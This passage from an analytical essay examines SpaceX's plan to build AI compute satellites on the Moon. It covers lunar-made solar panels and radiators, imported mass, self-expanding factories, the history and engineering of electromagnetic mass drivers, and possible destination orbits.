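The difficulty is the weight of the glass. At 12.1 percent efficiency, the satellite would need about 910 square meters of panel instead of 600. With a millimeter of glass on each side, the panels would weigh about 4.9 tons, more than twice as much as a whole AI1. The researchers had in mind a power plant on the ground, where the weight would not matter. For a satellite, the factory would have to make glass sheets about a tenth of a millimeter thick and many meters long without breaking them.

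Nobody has made these cells in a vacuum either. The solvents the team used to apply the perovskite would boil away on the Moon, so the factory would need a sealed chamber or a way to deposit the layer as vapor. The cells resisted radiation well in tests, but they would also have to withstand large temperature swings for years.

### Radiators, frames and wire

The metal parts are simpler to make. A radiator is mostly flat aluminum panels with coolant pipes running through them, and Blue Origin (2024) lists radiators among the products a factory could make from regolith metals. The factory could make frames and booms from a common family of aluminum alloys that need little besides magnesium and silicon, both plentiful in the soil. The vacuum also helps with welding because there is no air to spoil the joint.

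Weight is again the main concern with radiators. Forethought estimates that new ones could shed roughly 170 to 360 watts of heat per kilogram, but that assumes light carbon-fiber panels, which nobody has deployed at this scale. A lunar factory would have to use aluminum instead. It would also have to make panels that don't leak, because a pinhole could drain a coolant loop and disable the satellite.

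Rolling sheet metal and joining pipes are old techniques on Earth, but no one has yet done either on the Moon or with metal from real lunar soil. Of the products SpaceX wants to make there, sheet metal and pipes still look closest to mass production once the factory has a reliable supply of metal.

### How much would still come from Earth

The imported fraction depends on what a satellite contains, which SpaceX has not disclosed. The estimate below uses an AI1 mass of 2.1 tons, as implied by 70 kilowatts per ton at peak power. It assumes solar cells and cover glass a tenth of a millimeter thick over 600 square meters, and a radiator that sheds about 330 watts per kilogram. It also assumes that SpaceX can strip a 1.4-ton server rack down to about 250 kilograms of chips and boards. Any component's mass could easily be off by half.

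| Part | Mass (kg) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Radiator panels and pipes | 450 | Moon |
| Frame and booms | 350 | Moon |
| Cover glass | 150 | Moon |
| Power cables | 100 | Moon |
| Solar cells | 150 | Doubtful |
| Backing for the solar panels | 150 | Doubtful |
| Cold plates, pumps and hinges | 150 | Doubtful |
| Processors, memory and circuit boards | 250 | Earth |
| Power converters | 100 | Earth |
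| Thrusters and their propellant | 70 | Earth |
| Coolant, seals, insulation and glue | 70 | Earth |
| Batteries | 60 | Earth |
| Lasers, radios and sensors | 50 | Earth |
| **Total** | **2,100** | |

Between 600 and 1,050 kilograms of each satellite, or 29 to 50 percent, would have to come from Earth, depending on how many of the doubtful parts the Moon can supply. SpaceX's promise that most of the mass will be lunar therefore looks achievable, though only just if the Moon supplies none of those parts. Because SpaceX has to launch about ten tons for every ton it lands on the Moon, sending even 600 kilograms there would take more launch capacity than sending a finished satellite to low Earth orbit.

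The imported percentage can also mislead, because it falls when the lunar parts get heavier. Metzger and colleagues assume that early lunar hardware would weigh 2.5 times as much as its equivalent from Earth, since the first alloys would be poor. That assumption would cut the low estimate for this satellite to 14 percent without reducing the imported mass. A better measure is the imported mass per kilowatt, which is about 5 kilograms in the low case and 9 in the high one.

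At 5 kilograms of imports per kilowatt, building a terawatt of satellites a year would require five million tons from Earth. The 1,000 terawatts in Musk's February memo would require five billion tons. SpaceX told investors it would combine lunar metal with light parts from Earth, but that plan can't reach the output that Musk gives as the reason for going to the Moon. To reach it, the factory would also have to make most of the remaining 600 kilograms.

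### Energy for each satellite

This rough energy budget for one satellite assumes that lunar reactors would be about as efficient as aluminum smelters on Earth, and that making solar cells would take about 270 kilowatt-hours per kilogram.

| Step | Megawatt-hours |
|---|---|
| Melting 12 tons of soil | 10 |
| Separating the iron and silicon | 38 |
| Separating 1.2 tons of aluminum | 17 |
| Purifying silicon and making solar cells | 40 |
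| Shaping the metal | 5 |
| **Total** | **110** |

A factory making a gigawatt of satellites a year would thus draw about 105 megawatts around the clock, roughly six times what smelting and launching the metal alone would take. The factory could save electricity by melting the soil with sunlight focused by mirrors. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* describes mirrors or lenses that concentrate sunlight 10,000-fold and reach 1,800 °C.

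The energy budget also favors the plan. A satellite that supplies 120 kilowatts would generate the budgeted 110 megawatt-hours in 38 days. Even if the actual energy requirement were five times higher, the satellite would generate that much in a little over six months.

### A factory that builds its own expansion

SpaceX could deliver the whole factory by rocket, or land a small factory that makes most of the parts for a bigger one. Musk plans to use robots to scale up lunar industry, which implies the second approach. Engineers call the small factory a seed. Its closure is the share of its own mass that it can reproduce.

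NASA studied the idea at its Ames Research Center in California in the summer of 1980, and designed a 100-ton seed factory that would build a copy of itself in about a year. According to Metzger and colleagues, the design included 12 tons of paving robots, 4.4 tons of mining robots and 4 tons of robots for assembly and repair. A fully loaded Starship could land the whole factory in one trip.

If every factory made one copy of itself a year, a single 100-ton seed factory would grow to about 100,000 tons in ten years. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016) describes a seed factory of this size with a closure of 80 percent, which means that Earth supplies the other 20 percent of every copy. These imports would grow as fast as the factories and total about 20,000 tons over the ten years, half of it in the last year.

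Metzger and his coauthors, who all worked at Kennedy Space Center, tried to avoid this by starting with smaller, cruder machines. The first set weighs about 7.7 tons and runs on 64 kilowatts. It digs 20 kilograms of soil an hour and turns it into 4 kilograms of parts, using eight 3D printers and three humanoid robots that people on Earth control at first. These machines build a second generation that is heavier and less efficient. Each later generation adds new materials and capabilities, much as industry on Earth did after the 1700s.

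Most imports are electronics, and the imported share shrinks over time. The second generation imports complete electronic boxes. The third makes 90 percent of its electronics by mass on the Moon and imports the chips. The fourth makes 95 percent, the fifth makes 99 percent, including simple chips, and the sixth needs nothing from Earth.

With two years per generation, the model's outcomes vary widely. In its fastest version, a total of 41 tons of landed hardware would grow to 40,000 tons of machinery and as many as 100,000 robots. At half the manufacturing rate, 12 tons of landed hardware would grow to 156 tons and 60 robots. Slower robots would raise the landed mass to about 83 tons.

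Several assumptions are generous. The fast version needs each printer to make half a kilogram of parts an hour, while commercial printers at the time made 0.10 to 0.15. At the lower speeds, a generation could take ten years instead of two. Metzger and colleagues suggest casting parts in molds to speed up production, which seems sensible.

The machines also run 70 percent of the time, which requires a site on a ridge near a pole. At 40 percent, a more typical figure near the equator, the industry is less than a tenth as large. The metals refinery uses about 3.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per kilogram of metal. That could be enough for iron, but splitting aluminum oxide takes at least 5.5, even when mirrors supply the heat.

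The basic argument still holds, because growth would continue, only more slowly. Metzger and colleagues call their model very rough, and they leave out the cost of developing the machines. Nobody has built a factory like this on Earth, where it would be far easier to fix. The closest existing machine may be RepRap, a hobbyist 3D printer that prints many of its own plastic parts but needs people to supply the motors and electronics and assemble it.

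### The last few percent

Skeptics of self-expanding factories point out that the parts that are easy to make are also the heavy ones. A factory might soon make 80 percent of its own mass as frames, pipes and casings, but the rest would include bearings, motors, seals, sensors and chips, each of which needs a long supply chain. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips weighs about 180 tons, nearly twice as much as the entire 1980 seed factory, and contains around 100,000 parts.

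Making satellites takes a lot of industry. SpaceX's planned Gigasat factory, with a target output of a gigawatt a year, will cover 11 million square feet, about one square kilometer. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11 million square foot Gigasat factory* reports that it will make silicon ingots, wafers, solar cells, circuit boards and complete satellites. It will presumably still buy refined silicon and aluminum from other companies, and a lunar factory would have to make those too. A first lunar factory of 10,000 tons looks small by comparison with Gigasat.

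The missing parts matter more as the factory grows. Suppose the factory can make its own mass in products each year. At 100 kilowatts per ton, a terawatt of satellites would weigh ten million tons, so the factory would have to weigh about that much to make them in a year. Growing to that size from 10,000 tons takes ten doublings. The table shows what Earth would have to send for the factory's own growth, assuming ten launches per landing.

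| Closure | Imports (tons) | Landings | Launches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 million | 20,000 | 200,000 |
| 95% | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
| 99% | 100,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |

At 10,000 launches a year, the rate SpaceX needs for its 100-gigawatt stage, the growth would take 20 years at 80 percent closure and one year at 99 percent.

Defenders of the idea reply that a lunar factory doesn't have to copy everything in a factory on Earth. *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* argues that a short list of lunar materials is enough for a robotic infrastructure, including power generation and storage. Designers would choose parts to suit the materials, even if that meant a bigger motor or a clumsier pump. Metzger and colleagues add that the factory's controls could run on crude chips, and that the factory could grow more slowly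 if it fell short of its closure targets.

That reply works better for the factory than for the satellites it would build. An excavator can run on an old-fashioned chip, but an AI satellite with crude processors would be worth little, and competitive AI chips are unlikely to be made on the Moon for decades.

The factory may not have to make chips, because bare chips are light enough to ship from Earth. Each of Nvidia's current AI chips contains perhaps 5 grams of silicon, including its memory. All the bare chips in an AI1 probably weigh about a kilogram, so a terawatt of satellites would need only about 8,000 tons of them a year, or some 80 landings. The rest of the 600 kilograms is packaging, circuit boards, power converters, batteries, thrusters and fluids. Lunar materials could replace some of it. For example, manufacturers on Earth already make circuit boards from aluminum oxide, which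 the Moon has plenty of. Coolant, seals and thruster propellant would require elements that are scarce in lunar soil, and nobody has shown how to get enough of them from polar ice.

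## The electromagnetic launcher

A rocket could lift satellites off the Moon, but each flight would burn fuel that contains carbon or hydrogen, and lunar soil has very little of either. SpaceX wants to use an electric launcher called a mass driver instead. According to SpaceQ, it would be a linear electric motor that works somewhat like a railgun. Linear motors and railguns differ in important ways, and SpaceX has not said which design it prefers, how long the track would be or how quickly it would accelerate a satellite.

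### From coil to coil

A linear motor uses magnetic forces to push something along a track, much as an ordinary electric motor uses them to turn a shaft. The Princeton physicist Gerard O'Neill, who coined the term "mass driver," designed his mass driver as a long row of ring-shaped drive coils with a carrier flying through the middle. The carrier, which he called a bucket, holds the payload and has a superconducting coil. This coil has no electrical resistance, so it keeps its current and magnetic field throughout the trip.

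O'Neill explained the sequence in the Space Studies Institute's *SSI Newsletters* (1980). As the carrier approaches a drive coil, a capacitor (a device that stores electric charge) sends a pulse of current through the coil, which pulls the carrier forward. When the drive coil and the carrier's coil are level, the force can only stretch or squeeze the carrier's coil, so the current passes through zero at that moment. It then reverses and pushes the carrier away. A second set of coils, placed between those of the first, pushes hardest where the first set's force drops to zero.

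Light beams across the track detect the carrier and trigger the switches. O'Neill's lunar design had coils about 30 centimeters across, and at the fast end of the track the current had to rise to several thousand amperes and return to zero in less than 50 millionths of a second. A satellite would need much wider coils, spaced farther apart, so the pulses could last longer, but each pulse would have to deliver far more energy.

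Magnetic repulsion holds the carrier off the track. The carrier's moving magnets induce currents in aluminum strips along the sides, and those currents create a field that repels the magnets. The closer the carrier drifts to a strip, the harder the strip pushes it back. The repulsion is too weak to support the carrier at low speed, so it would need wheels or some other support at the start.

Once the carrier reaches full speed, the coils brake it slightly and the payload slides out of the front. The carrier follows a gentle curve into a second row of coils, which slows it down and works as a generator, returning energy for the next launch. The carrier then rounds a bend back to the start. O'Neill put the efficiency of the whole machine at 70 to 95 percent.

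### Why the Moon and not Earth

The energy needed to leave a body rises with the square of its escape velocity. Earth's escape velocity is 4.7 times the Moon's, so launching each kilogram from Earth takes about 22 times as much energy. An electromagnetic launcher on Earth that accelerated a satellite at ten times Earth's gravity would need a track about 640 kilometers long. The satellite would then hit the air at more than 11 kilometers per second.

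The atmosphere does not completely rule out an electromagnetic launcher on Earth. In *Mass Driver Update* (1980), Henry Kolm, an MIT physicist who worked with O'Neill, described one that would fire a one-ton projectile shaped like a telephone pole at 12.3 kilometers per second. He relied on work by Chul Park and Stuart Bowen, who had found at a 1977 NASA summer study that such a projectile would lose only about 3 percent of its mass and 20 percent of its energy to the atmosphere. But it would need a carbon heat shield and would have to withstand 1,000 g. Each shot would take 76 gigajoules, about 27 times as much energy per ton as a launch from the Moon. A satellite made mostly of thin panels is a poor fit for such a projectile.

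### The numbers for one satellite

At the S-1's 100 kilowatts per ton, a satellite with 120 kilowatts of compute weighs 1.2 tons. Three formulas give the basic requirements for launching it, before losses:

Energy per kilogram = v² / 2

Track length = v² / 2a

Peak power = m a v

Here v is the launch speed, a is the acceleration and m is the mass. At 2.38 kilometers per second, the energy is 2,380² / 2, or about 2.8 megajoules per kilogram. Launching the whole satellite takes 3.4 gigajoules, or about 940 kilowatt-hours, as much as it would generate in eight hours in space.

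The acceleration does not change the energy, but it changes almost everything else:

| Acceleration | Track length | Time on the track | Peak power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 g | 29 km | 24 seconds | 280 MW |
| 100 g | 2.9 km | 2.4 seconds | 2.8 GW |
| 1,000 g | 290 m | 0.24 seconds | 28 GW |

These figures leave out the carrier. *Mass Drivers III*, by Arnold, Bowen and colleagues, describes NASA's 1977 design, in which the empty carrier weighs 2.26 times as much as its payload. A carrier that heavy would more than triple the peak power, although the brakes would recover most of the extra energy. If the braking force equaled the accelerating force, the braking section would add 69 percent to the track's length, extending the 10 g track to 49 kilometers. In a later design, the carrier has only about a quarter of the payload's mass, which would make the total length about 35 kilometers.

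A track that long has to follow the curve of the Moon. At escape velocity, a satellite tends to fly off the track with a net upward force equal to its lunar weight, so the guideway has to hold it down as well as support it. The satellite leaves nearly parallel to the ground, so there can't be any hills in its way.

AI1 is also heavier than the example, at 1.7 to 2.1 tons according to SpaceX's published figures. A 2.1-ton satellite would need 75 percent more energy and peak power than the example, but the same track length.

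### From one launch to a terawatt

The table uses the same 1.2-ton satellite and assumes that the launcher runs all year.

| Compute launched per year | Time between launches | Average power before losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 63 minutes | 0.9 MW |
| 100 GW | 38 seconds | 90 MW |
| 1 TW | 3.8 seconds | 0.9 GW |
| 1,000 TW | 264 launches a second | 900 GW |

To launch a terawatt of satellites a year, the launcher would use about as much power as one large nuclear reactor produces. This is around 1 percent of what the factory would use if making each satellite takes an estimated 110 megawatt-hours. If the launcher shut down during the lunar night, as the 1977 design did, it would have to fire every 1.9 seconds and draw twice as much power by day.

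The 1,000 terawatts in Musk's February memo would be much harder to reach. If each track fired every 3.8 seconds, SpaceX would need 1,000 tracks. At 10 g, their accelerating sections alone would total 29,000 kilometers, more than two and a half times the Moon's circumference. Firing each track once per second would reduce the number to 264, but a crew or robot would then have one second to load each satellite.

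### A century of electric guns

The Norwegian physicist Kristian Birkeland began building electromagnetic guns in 1901. His largest fired 10-kilogram iron projectiles at 80 to 100 meters per second, according to Snow and Kolm's *Electromagnetic Launch of Lunar Material*. He ran out of money, and no power source at the time could supply the short, strong pulses he needed. In the 1930s Edwin Northrup, a professor at Princeton, built several more. He also wrote a novel in which an electromagnetic gun sends two people around the Moon.

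In a 1950 paper in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, the British writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed electromagnetic launching as a serious aid to spaceflight. Snow and Kolm list his paper first among the studies of how to deliver lunar oxygen to Earth orbit.

Robert Heinlein made the idea famous in *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, his 1966 novel about a lunar colony that ships grain to Earth with an electromagnetic catapult and, when it rebels, uses the catapult to throw rocks. In his February 2026 talk, Musk called the mass driver a concept from science fiction. In *How to build a lunar mass driver* (2026), the engineer and blogger Casey Handmer traces Musk's proposal to Heinlein's novel and to O'Neill's book *The High Frontier*.

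O'Neill proposed his mass driver in 1974 to supply raw material for building large space colonies. NASA studied it over several summers. The 1975 version, which the National Space Society's *The Mass Driver* describes, would have accelerated carriers of less than 10 kilograms at 29 g along 10 kilometers of track. The 1977 version would have launched 10.5-kilogram loads of soil four times a second, at 1,000 g, for a total of 650,000 tons a year. One terawatt of satellites a year would weigh about 15 times as much.

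Kolm, O'Neill and a group of MIT students built the first prototype, Mass Driver I, in 1977 from about $3,000 worth of scrounged parts. It had 20 coils along a two-meter track, powered by camera-flash capacitors, according to *Basic coaxial mass driver construction and testing*. It reached an acceleration of 33 g, which, if sustained, would have brought its carrier to about 36 meters per second by the end of the track. The carrier slid along copper tubes instead of levitating.

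The Space Studies Institute's *Research Report* describes two more prototypes. Mass Driver II added levitation and optical triggering and accelerated at nearly 500 g. Its designers aimed for a speed of 112 meters per second without a payload. Mass Driver III exceeded 1,800 g and used coils that only pull, which keeps the carrier centered.

Space Studies Institute's *History* notes that a lunar launcher would need to be only 160 meters long at 1,800 g. The arithmetic is right, but a launcher that short would work only if the coils and switches performed just as well at 2.38 kilometers per second, about 21 times the speed Mass Driver II was designed for. The prototypes showed that coils can push hard enough, but came nowhere near showing that the timing works at full speed.

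In 1978 Kolm proposed a different machine, the quenchgun, which stores the energy for a launch in the superconducting coils of its barrel. Each coil gives up its energy as the carrier passes, then loses its superconductivity ("quenches") so that it can't pull the carrier back. Researchers tested a small model built with ordinary conductors in 1985. Snow and Kolm then designed a lunar version to launch one-ton tanks of oxygen every two hours.

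### What exists now

Interest has revived in the past few years. The defense company General Atomics builds the electromagnetic catapult on the aircraft carrier USS *Gerald R. Ford* and has proposed adapting it for the Moon. Its design would launch 100-kilogram packages into low lunar orbit at 1.68 kilometers per second, according to David in *Could we launch resources from the moon with electromagnetic railguns?* The first goal is 100 launches without replacing a part. At one terawatt a year, SpaceX's launcher would make 100 launches in just over six minutes.

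Other designs are for ice, oxygen or general cargo. *Lunar Electromotive Launcher* (Ala, Anderson and colleagues, 2025), a student project sponsored by Lockheed Martin, studied a coil launcher at the south pole that would carry ice for making rocket fuel. *Minimal mass design of a tensegrity tower for lunar electromagnetic launching* (2021) is closer to Musk's plan, with a payload of 1,500 kilograms and a speed of 2.2 kilometers per second. It focuses on the lightest structure that would keep the long barrel from buckling.

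*Strategic Implications of Lunar Mass Drivers as a Dual-Use Technology* (Sonntag, 2026) describes a rotating launcher that Chinese researchers proposed in 2024. Magnets would hold up an arm as it spun around a circular track less than 100 meters across, and the arm would release its payload at more than the Moon's escape velocity. Each launch would use about 1.3 megawatt-hours, and braking the arm would recover up to 70 percent of that. But a payload moving that fast in so small a circle would experience more than 11,000 g. A folded satellite probably could not survive that, though a block of metal could.

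The table compares what Musk's launcher would need with the most similar machines engineers have built. The last column gives kinetic energy as a share of the satellite's 3.4 gigajoules.

| Machine | Mass moved | Speed | Share of the energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US carrier catapult | 45 tons | 67 m/s | 3% |
| US Navy railgun, 2008 | 3 kg | 2,500 m/s | 0.3% |
| Japanese maglev train, 2015 | Roughly 175 tons | 168 m/s | About 70% |
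| Chinese maglev test sled, 2025 | About 1 ton | 194 m/s | 0.6% |
| Lunar launcher | 1.2 tons | 2,380 m/s | 100% |

The Chinese sled is the best match. In December 2025, engineers at the National University of Defense Technology accelerated it to 700 kilometers an hour in two seconds, an average of about 10 g, and the sled had nearly the right mass. Launching a satellite would require the same acceleration for 12 times as long, to reach 12 times the speed. The railgun has already exceeded that launch speed, but with a projectile of about 1/400 of the satellite's mass.

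Engineers have already achieved the required mass, speed and acceleration, and most of the required energy, but only in separate machines. Nothing in the physics suggests that a machine combining them is impossible. A test track on the Moon would not need the vacuum tube that a full-speed test on Earth would.

### Can a satellite survive the launch?

Musk's use of the term "mass driver" annoys some of O'Neill's successors. Smith (2026), in *Mass Drivers. From the ones who actually made the real ones*, a post on the Space Studies Institute's website, argues that a mass driver is a looped machine that throws many small loads of raw material to a construction site in space. By that definition, a catapult for large AI satellites doesn't qualify. The choice of word hardly matters, but the two payloads differ in how much acceleration they can take. A bag of soil can easily withstand 1,000 g, which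 could damage a satellite's solar panels, hinges, pipes and pumps.

The chips are the parts least at risk from the acceleration. Guided artillery shells contain electronics that survive more than 10,000 g, and at 1,000 g a bare 5-gram chip would press on its mount as hard as a 5-kilogram weight does on Earth. The panels are more fragile, but they may also survive if they are stacked flat, so that the acceleration presses them together. If SpaceX folded 600 square meters of panel into 60 layers, each weighing 0.75 kilograms per square meter, the pressure on the bottom layer at 100 g would be less than half of sea-level air pressure.

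Liquids are harder to deal with. In a coolant pipe that stands three meters tall, the pressure at the bottom would rise by about 3 atmospheres at 10 g and 29 at 100 g, if the coolant is as dense as water. SpaceX could lay the pipes flat or make them stronger, but stronger pipes weigh more. The launcher's magnetic field could also induce currents in the satellite's aluminum and heat it. But the field would travel with the carrier, so it would be almost steady on board, and a metal shield could absorb much of the remaining ripple.

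Rockets already subject satellites to around 6 g and a lot of vibration, so a 10 g track would require fairly modest design changes. Even 100 g looks possible for a satellite designed to withstand it. Sonntag gives a one-ton quenchgun a barrel of just 147 meters, but the resulting 1,150 g looks much too harsh. The gun would also reach only about 1.7 kilometers per second, which is enough for lunar orbit but not to escape the Moon's gravity.

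SpaceX could avoid the problem by launching metal, glass or raw soil and assembling the satellites in space. This would allow a much shorter track, but SpaceX would have to catch the loads and build a second factory in orbit. Handmer describes versions of this idea, which is close to O'Neill's original plan.

### Storing the energy

Launching at 100 g takes 2.8 gigawatts at its peak, far more than the 0.9 gigawatts needed on average to launch a terawatt of satellites a year, so the launcher has to store energy between launches and release it quickly. O'Neill's design used capacitors, and *Shielded dumbbell L5 settlement* (2020) names them as a major cost of any lunar mass driver. Arnold and colleagues assumed 8 kilograms of capacitor per kilojoule. At that rate, storing 3.4 gigajoules would take about 27,000 tons. Modern capacitors can hold roughly ten times as much per kilogram, but that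 would still leave 2,700 tons, or 27 Starship loads.

The quenchgun needs no capacitors. Sonntag puts the complete one-ton version, with its power supply, refrigerator and radiators, at about 372 tons. It would need 350 kilowatts to fire every two hours, or 20 megawatts to fire every two minutes. Even at the faster rate, SpaceX would need about 32 quenchguns to launch a terawatt a year. They would also have to stay extremely cold, and an uncontrolled quench can destroy the barrel.

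A long track also reduces the problem because several satellites would share it. At 10 g, each satellite would spend 24 seconds on the track, so with a launch every 3.8 seconds there would be six or seven on it at once, each in its own section. Their combined demand would vary only between about 0.76 and 1.04 gigawatts, and a power plant could supply most of that directly. Sonntag rejects long linear motors for the Moon because the track would be heavy and expensive. That makes sense for launching oxygen, but for satellites a long track both limits acceleration and steadies power demand, and the factory could make most of it from lunar aluminum. If each meter weighed half a ton, 29 kilometers of track would weigh about 14,500 tons.

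### Wear, dust and alignment

Wear rules out the railgun, the simplest kind of launcher. A railgun passes a huge current through a sliding contact between two rails, and the heat erodes the rails. Sonntag reports that the Navy's rails lasted for hundreds of firings. At one firing every 3.8 seconds, a set that lasted for 400 would wear out in 25 minutes.

Coils don't have this problem because nothing touches them, but they and their switches can still fail. A 29-kilometer track with a coil every half meter would have 58,000 coils. At 8.3 million launches a year, the coils would fire a total of about 480 billion times a year. If one firing in 100 million broke something, robots would have to make about 13 repairs a day. A single failed coil would hardly matter, though, because the coils around it could make up the missing push.

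A more serious failure would be a carrier hitting the guideway near full speed. The satellite alone would release as much energy as 0.8 tons of TNT. SpaceX would probably want at least two tracks, so that one accident could not stop all its launches.

Landing ships throw lunar dust a long way, and some of the grains contain iron that magnets attract. A one-milligram grain on the track would hit the carrier with about 3 joules of energy near the exit, enough to chip it. A roof or tunnel over the track would keep out most of the dust and reduce temperature swings. At the equator, an unshaded aluminum track 29 kilometers long would expand by about 200 meters between the coldest part of the night and noon.

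Alignment may be the hardest part of building the track. At 2.38 kilometers per second, a ripple one millimeter high that repeats every 100 meters would shake the satellite sideways at about 2.3 g. *Mass Drivers I*, by Arnold, Bowen and colleagues, suggests measuring the carrier's position with light and correcting it with steering coils along the way. Electronics have plenty of time to do this, since the carrier moves less than 3 millimeters in a millionth of a second.

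Aiming is easier for satellites than it was for O'Neill's loads of soil. NASA's 1975 design had to keep speed errors below one millimeter per second, presumably because the loads could not steer and had to reach a distant target. An AI satellite would have thrusters. With 20 kilograms of propellant and an exhaust speed of 15 kilometers per second, it could change its speed by about 250 meters per second, although electric thrusters might take weeks to do it.

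A big error could still be dangerous. A satellite that left the track at only 2 kilometers per second would swing around the Moon instead of escaping, and return to ground level about four hours later, within about 70 kilometers of the launcher. Either the track would need a way to stop a failing launch early, or the satellite would need a small rocket to avoid the crash.

### A launcher that is also a gun

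Heinlein's rebels used their catapult as a weapon, and Sonntag, writing for the American Foreign Policy Council, thinks a real one could be used the same way. A launcher that can send a ton of cargo toward Earth can also send a one-ton slug. Sonntag calculates that even if half the slug's mass were used for steering, it could strike with 3.4 gigajoules, nearly twice the energy of a Tomahawk cruise missile. Launching the satellite takes the same amount of energy.

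Each shot from such a weapon would deliver modest energy, but a launcher built for a terawatt a year would fire about 23,000 times a day. If every shot were one of Sonntag's slugs, a day's fire would deliver the energy of about 18,000 tons of TNT, slightly more than the Hiroshima bomb, spread over thousands of impacts. Sonntag adds that early-warning satellites detect the heat of rocket engines near Earth and would not detect an electric launch from the Moon.

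There are good reasons to doubt that anyone would choose the launcher as a weapon. Its slugs would take days to reach Earth. The launcher would be too big to hide, and the victim could retaliate against its owner's people and cities on Earth. The track would be kilometers long and unable to turn, so if SpaceX built it in a place and direction suited to sending satellites away from Earth, a direct shot at Earth would be difficult without a rocket motor on the slug. Satellites near the Moon might be easier targets.

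None of this would necessarily reassure a rival government, which could not tell cargo from a weapon by watching the launcher. Sonntag recommends using radar and telescopes to track everything that leaves the Moon, giving advance notice of major operations and adopting a new treaty with rules for launchers. The Outer Space Treaty already bans military bases and weapons tests on the Moon, but it does not restrict a civilian launcher that someone could later misuse. SpaceX could easily publish each launch's time and path in advance, and other countries could check the path with their own instruments.

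## Where the satellites would go and what work they could do

The Space Review reports that Musk wants the satellites launched from the Moon to go into "deep space," but he has not named an orbit. In its S-1, SpaceX describes a "petawatt-scale AI constellation" made on the Moon and launched from there, but does not say where it would fly.

Much of the news coverage suggests that the satellites would orbit Earth. Newser's *Musk Says He Plans to Build Factories on the Moon* (2026) says the launcher would send satellites "into orbit," and TechSpot calls them part of an "orbiting AI data center." Both phrases could also describe an orbit around the Moon or the Sun, but most readers will picture Earth. TechSpot also gives a launch speed of 3,800 miles per hour, or 1.7 kilometers per second, which would put a satellite into orbit around the Moon but not let it escape the Moon's gravity. Patrick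 Suermann, the construction professor who spoke to Kovac, mentioned the space between Earth and the Moon, low Earth orbit and Mars as destinations.

"Deep space" is not much more precise. Under international radio rules, it begins 2 million kilometers from Earth, about five times the Moon's distance, but people at NASA often use the term for trips to the Moon. Musk could mean either the Earth-Moon region or an orbit around the Sun. The choice affects what equipment each satellite needs and which customers it could serve.

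### Four destinations

The Moon circles Earth at 1.02 km/s. A satellite that only just escapes the Moon keeps roughly that speed, so it ends up circling Earth at about the Moon's distance. Escaping Earth from there takes 1.44 km/s, so the satellite needs only another 0.42 km/s in the direction the Moon is moving. The launcher can supply this cheaply, because launch speeds combine as squares:

Launch speed = √(escape velocity² + speed left over²)

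Reaching an orbit around the Sun requires a launch speed of √(2.38² + 0.42²), or 2.42 km/s, which takes only about 3 percent more energy than escaping the Moon.

Reaching low Earth orbit requires a faster launch, at 2.52 km/s. After escaping the Moon's gravity, the satellite must still be moving at 0.83 km/s relative to the Moon, in the direction opposite to the Moon's orbital motion. This cancels most of the orbital speed it shares with the Moon and lets it fall toward Earth. Five days later, it passes 600 kilometers above Earth at 10.6 km/s. A circular orbit at that height requires 7.6 km/s, so the satellite is moving 3 km/s too fast. Unless it brakes, it will swing back out to the Moon's distance.

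The table uses geostationary orbit, 35,786 kilometers up, as the example of a high Earth orbit. The speeds come from simplified two-body calculations.

| Destination | Launch speed (km/s) | Speed change after launch (km/s) | Means of changing speed | Sunlight | Radiation | Shortest delay, there and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low Earth orbit, 600 km | 2.52 | 3.0 | Large engine or heat shield | Nearly constant in the best orbits | Lowest | 0.004 seconds |
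| Geostationary orbit | 2.45 | 1.1 | Engine | About 99% of the time | High, from trapped electrons | 0.24 seconds |
| Earth-Moon region | 2.4–2.5 | Roughly 0.1–0.4 | Small thrusters | Nearly constant | Solar storms and cosmic rays | About 2.6 seconds at the Moon's distance |
| Orbit around the Sun | 2.42 | 0–0.2 | Small thrusters | Constant | Solar storms and cosmic rays | 10 seconds to 33 minutes |

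SpaceX would have to choose among these destinations before building the track. The Moon keeps the same face toward Earth, so a fixed track always points the same way relative to the Moon's motion. A track that throws satellites forward to escape Earth's gravity can't also throw them backward toward low Earth orbit.

### Braking at Earth

A rocket engine burning methane and oxygen could remove the extra 3 km/s. By the rocket equation, a 1.2-ton satellite would need about 1.5 tons of propellant, plus tanks and an engine. The factory could supply the oxygen, but about a third of a ton of methane would have to come from Earth unless the base found enough carbon. SpaceX has to launch about ten tons for every ton it lands on the Moon, so delivering that methane would use more than three tons of launch capacity, enough to put nearly three finished satellites directly into low Earth orbit.

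Electric thrusters use propellant more efficiently, but they push so gently that the satellite would have to spiral inward. From the Moon's distance, this takes a speed change of about 6.5 km/s, more than twice that of a single hard burn. With an exhaust speed of 15 km/s, the satellite would need about 650 kilograms of propellant, roughly doubling the mass that has to come from Earth for each satellite.

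The satellite could instead brake by dipping into the upper atmosphere behind a heat shield, then use a small burn to raise its orbit back out of the atmosphere. It would have to shed about 27 megajoules per kilogram, more than eight times the energy the mass driver gave it, with its solar panels folded. A gentler method is to skim the thinnest air hundreds of times. NASA's Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter did this at Mars for about five months in 2006, with its panels open. At Earth, each lap would take the satellite through the radiation belts, where the planet's magnetic field traps fast protons and electrons.

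The shield looks like the best of these options because the factory might be able to make it from lunar material. But launching a terawatt of satellites a year would send about 23,000 a day toward Earth's atmosphere, and governments would surely want a say in that. The satellites would also add to the crowding in low Earth orbit and eventually burn up, causing damage that building on the Moon could otherwise avoid.

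### Farther out

Geostationary orbit requires about a third as much braking as low orbit, but it lies in the outer radiation belt and has limited room. One year's output at a terawatt would be 8.3 million satellites. Spaced evenly around the 265,000-kilometer ring, they would be 32 meters apart, less than half their 70-meter wingspan. SpaceX could use other high orbits, but most of those below about 60,000 kilometers also cross the radiation belts.

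Satellites in the Earth-Moon region would stay clear of the belts, and many orbits there need no more than the 20 kilograms of propellant a satellite might carry to correct launch errors. But debris in the region does not clear easily on its own. The Sun, Earth and Moon all pull on a dead satellite, which can make its path hard to predict, and some dead satellites would hit the Moon, where the factory is.

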